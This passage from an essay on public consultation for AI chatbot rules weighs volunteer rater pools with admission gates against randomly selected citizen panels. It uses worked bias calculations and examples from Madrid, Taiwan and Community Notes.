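The best argument for an admission rule is that it selects people who will do careful, tedious work for free. Community Notes attracts far more raters in a month than any citizens' panel has members. Someone who rates dozens of notes carefully to earn the right to write them is probably willing to read a long list of proposed rules for a chatbot.

A standing pool can also respond to new problems. If users started asking a chatbot for an unforeseen kind of advice, a company could consult its pool that week. The main published defense of the admission rules is still Twitter's unproven claim, quoted by BGR, that they improved notes.

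Critics doubt that persistence makes people good judges. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* states that the busiest contributors "are not neutral volunteers". The admission rules may also push people to rate as they expect others to, although the evidence is mixed.

### The case for a lottery

Random selection reaches people who would never have put themselves forward. newDemocracy's *The City of Madrid's Citizen Council* (2018), a design proposal by an Australian research group, criticizes online participation platforms for hearing mostly from "the loudest and most frequent voices" and argues that proposals on them succeed through campaigning, which takes money. The group has a stake in this because it designs randomly selected panels for governments, but Madrid's experience supports the argument. According to Participedia's *El Observatorio de la Ciudad (The City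 Observatory)*, an entry in an online collection of participation projects, the city's open district forums attracted existing organizations instead of ordinary residents.

When Madrid later drew a panel by lot, researchers interviewed seven of its members. All were unhappy with how the city was run, but this had not led them to join a forum or an association. They did accept the invitation to the panel. Seven interviews are too few to show how common this pattern is, but defenders of the lottery would expect it.

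Those defenders sometimes claim too much. Theorists tend to praise an idealized lottery in which nobody declines, as de Azevedo and Gölz point out. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) puts the acceptance rate for invitations at 8 to 13%, which is higher than the median of 4% that Spada and Peixoto found, but still calls it "notoriously low".

The same paper points out that few people would ever get a seat. If a country with 50 million adults convened a new panel of 100 every month, it would fill 72,000 seats in 60 years, so only about one adult in 700 would serve. The paper suggests that AI tools could help far more people think through an issue individually. That would give more people a say, but if they chose for themselves whether to take part, the results would again give too much weight to the views of the keenest.

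Bouricius (2013), in *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition*, answers the objection that few people get a seat by comparing panels to juries. The same is true of trials, and jurors don't represent voters. A randomly chosen jury is useful because its decision should resemble what the community would decide if everyone had the time and information. That resemblance depends on who accepts, so Bouricius wants service on the deciding body to be nominally mandatory in a state or national system, but a company can't compel anyone to attend.

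### When a consultation has to speak for everyone

How much a company needs a representative result depends partly on whether people can avoid its product. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine reasons for letting the people affected by an AI system set its rules instead of experts in ethics. They think the most promising reason is that an AI system can be used to coerce people. For example, an assistant might refuse to buy meat because its developer built in a rule against it.

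They add that the user isn't coerced if it's easy to buy the meat without the assistant or to use another one. By this reasoning, a company whose chatbot is one of many could reasonably rely on volunteers. The case for a lottery is much stronger if an assistant becomes the standard way to shop or deal with the government.

Steingrüber and Baum also see problems with the democratic approach. Any procedure rests on values, such as equal votes, that some people could reject. Deeply divided people may also agree on too little to regulate an AI system effectively. Anthropic's consultation had a similar problem because the public constitution left out the main disagreements. A representative sample wouldn't have solved it, and might have made it worse by bringing in more disagreement.

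### Does agreeing with past outcomes show competence?

Rating records can separate careful raters from guessers if the system's final verdicts are usually correct. Suppose people check chatbot answers for medical errors, and 90% of the system's final verdicts are right. A careful rater who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the system's, would match 74% of the verdicts (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Someone guessing would match 50%. The 0.66 cut-off for the Rater Helpfulness Score would keep the careful rater and drop the guesser.

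Suppose the question is whether a chatbot should write jokes about religion. If most of the pool comes from one of two groups, the verdict will tend to follow that group's preferences. A typical member of that group might match 80% of such verdicts, and a typical member of the other group 45%. The cut-off would keep the first person and drop the second, even if both read everything with equal care and answered honestly.

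Bridging reduces this problem, since questions that split the groups don't affect anyone's score. But the score then depends on questions where both groups mostly agree. Perhaps 90% of people in each group want a chatbot to suggest calling the police when a user describes violence at home. Some of the other 10% may be immigrants who would risk deportation if the police came. A 10% minority is often wrong on a factual question, but these people may have noticed something the others missed, and the gate would count their answers as errors.

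Condorcet's jury theorem is often used to defend the judgment of large groups. If each voter is right 60% of the time and votes independently, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time. An admission rule that raised the average voter's accuracy would make the majority even more reliable. Steingrüber and Baum object that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer. People often consult the public because they aren't sure that one exists. The theorem would also apply to a group made up only of experts, so it doesn't by itself favor consulting the public.

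Organizers of a consultation can check participants' effort without judging their opinions, for example by testing whether they understood the briefing or by repeating a question later to see whether their answers are consistent. A comprehension test excludes people who read poorly, but neither check rewards anyone for siding with the majority.

### One principle, several samples

Suppose the public is split evenly into groups A and B, and a consultation asks whether a chatbot should follow a certain principle. In group A, 70% support it, and in group B, 40% do, so 55% of the public supports it. Four in five volunteers come from A. An admission rule then accepts 90% of the volunteers from A and half of those from B.

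| Who answers | Share from A | Overall support | Support within B | Majority in both groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open volunteers | 80% | 64% | 40% | No |
| Volunteers who pass the gate | 88% | 66% | 40% | No |
| Random sample of 1,000 | about 50% | 55%, give or take 3 points | about 40% | No |
| Volunteers who pass a gate that favors B's supporters | 88% | 69% | 60% | Yes |

The gate in the second row gives a slightly worse result than open volunteering because it removes more people from B. The random sample is right on average, but the three-point margin applies only if everyone answers. If people in A were twice as likely to accept an invitation, the sample would show 60%.

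If the rule requires a majority in both groups, the principle fails in the first three rows. Organizers could also correct the overall figure by weighting the groups equally, which brings support among the volunteers back to 55%. Both remedies require enough people from B and a way to identify them. With only 50 volunteers, ten would come from B, and five of those would pass the gate. There is about a 32% chance that at least three of the five would support the principle, and it would then pass under the two-majority rule.

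The last row shows a more serious failure. This gate also keeps half of B, but it keeps three quarters of the members who support the principle and only a third of those who oppose it. That could happen if it scored people on similar principles that most of the pool liked. Of the remaining members of B, 60% support the principle, so it passes in both groups, although most of the full group B opposes it. Weighting by group can't correct this, because the gate has changed the mix of opinions within B.

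### Volunteers draft, a random panel decides

Bouricius proposes letting volunteers write laws and leaving the decision to people selected by lot, because one extra vote almost never changes a decision but one new fact or argument can. An unrepresentative group can therefore be very useful for collecting ideas, as long as nobody treats its members as a representative sample of the public.

In Bouricius's design, anyone can join a drafting group of about a dozen people. A panel of perhaps 150, drawn by lot from people willing to serve, combines and amends the drafts. A separate jury of at least 400 then hears the case for and against, and votes by secret ballot without discussion, to avoid groupthink. Bouricius says the volunteer groups "should not make ultimate decisions", partly because special interests would join them. He expects the groups to write more moderate proposals if they know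 a random jury will decide. The idea goes back to ancient Athens, where citizens could propose laws but randomly selected panels had to approve them.

In 2019, Madrid combined open online proposals with a panel chosen by lot. Residents could already propose policies on the city's website, but a proposal needed the support of 1% of registered voters to move forward, and by 2018 only two of about 26,000 had reached that level. The city therefore created a panel to review popular proposals and send the best to a referendum. It wrote to 30,000 randomly chosen addresses and drew 49 members and 49 stand-ins by lot, with quotas for age, gender and area. According to Framer Framed (2020), an Amsterdam art space, members met for seven hours on eight Saturdays a year and received €65 per session.

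Paying all 49 members would have cost about €25,500 a year, or roughly €9 per person per hour. Postage, staff and seven facilitators cost extra. At the same rate, paying a one-day jury of 400 to consider a single question would cost €26,000.

Madrid's panel met only once before local elections brought its opponents to power. They turned it back into a body of officials, arguing that the city already had enough ways for people to take part. We can learn little from this about how well the design works, but the closure shows that a panel depends on its sponsor. A company that sponsored a panel on AI behavior could drop it just as easily.

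Random panels also lose members. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* explains that people tend to drop out at the last minute, so organizers have to choose replacements before they know who will leave. Madrid used 49 stand-ins to deal with this problem. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) looks for the set of stand-ins that would best keep a panel balanced.

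In 2024, Germany held a randomly selected panel on disinformation whose members also worked with input from thousands of people online, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026). Randomly selected panels usually send 10,000 to 30,000 invitations to fill 30 to 200 seats, according to the same paper.

One danger is that volunteers decide what the panel considers. If nobody from group B writes a proposal, the panel may never discuss what B cares about. Letting the panel write its own proposals, as Madrid did, is an easy safeguard. The sponsor's staff can also use the briefing material to steer a panel, and Bouricius would have another randomly selected council hear complaints about bias. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025), a draft paper, warns that existing designs for random bodies could become "polarized, insular, and corrupt",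 and prefers large, short-term juries that choose among bills written by elected legislators.

### A random panel with light checks

Organizers can also have a random sample do all the writing and rating, and remove only obvious spam. Taiwan's consultation came closest to this, though it also recruited some digital professionals. Fewer than one in a hundred of the text messages it sent got a valid reply, so most of the work is in reaching people.

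Light checks are usually enough for votes. If 10% of the random sample in the example clicked at random, measured support would fall from 55% to 54.5%, a much smaller error than the nine points caused by relying on volunteers. Spam is a bigger problem in written statements, because someone has to read them all. Anthropic's team could have let everyone vote and checked only the statements, instead of screening out people who didn't follow AI news.

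Organizers who can't afford random invitations could draw a balanced panel from people who already rate chatbot answers. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried this in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, using PRISM, a public dataset with the ratings and demographic traits of 1,394 people. They used the LEXIMIN selection algorithm to pick 145 raters who matched US adults on seven traits, then trained one language model on the panel's preferences and another on everyone's. GPT-5.2 judged which model's answers better fit the 75 principles from Anthropic's public consultation. The panel's model won 61.8% of the comparisons, though it was trained on about a tenth of the data.

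It is unclear how much of this gain came from better representation. The researchers also trained a model on all the raters, weighting each by their chance of selection for the panel. Averaged over many panels, this method has the same training goal as training on a panel, but the weighted model beat the unweighted one only 52% of the time. The researchers trained on just one panel, so the panel model's success may be partly due to luck or to the smaller dataset. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members lived in the United States. All the raters had signed up to rate, so the study tests quotas, not random invitations.

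### A random check on volunteers

X already lets a random group of contributors block a note that the usual raters approved. A consultation could use a similar check, but with people from outside the volunteer pool. None of the five AI consultations described earlier had such a check.

The check would be fairly small if it covered only the principles volunteers had approved. If volunteers approved 95 principles, each checker voted on 30, and the organizers wanted 200 votes on each principle, they would need about 630 people for a short online survey. In the earlier example, about 100 of the 200 votes on the principle would come from group B. The chance that a majority of those 100 votes would support it is only about 2%, so the check would almost certainly catch the principle that the biased gate let through.

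The checkers could restore good principles that the volunteers had rejected only by voting on those too. With 275 proposed statements, as in Anthropic's consultation, that would take about 1,830 people. Organizers could save money by having the checkers vote on every approved principle but only a random selection of the rejected ones. They could still estimate how often the volunteers reject something the public wants.
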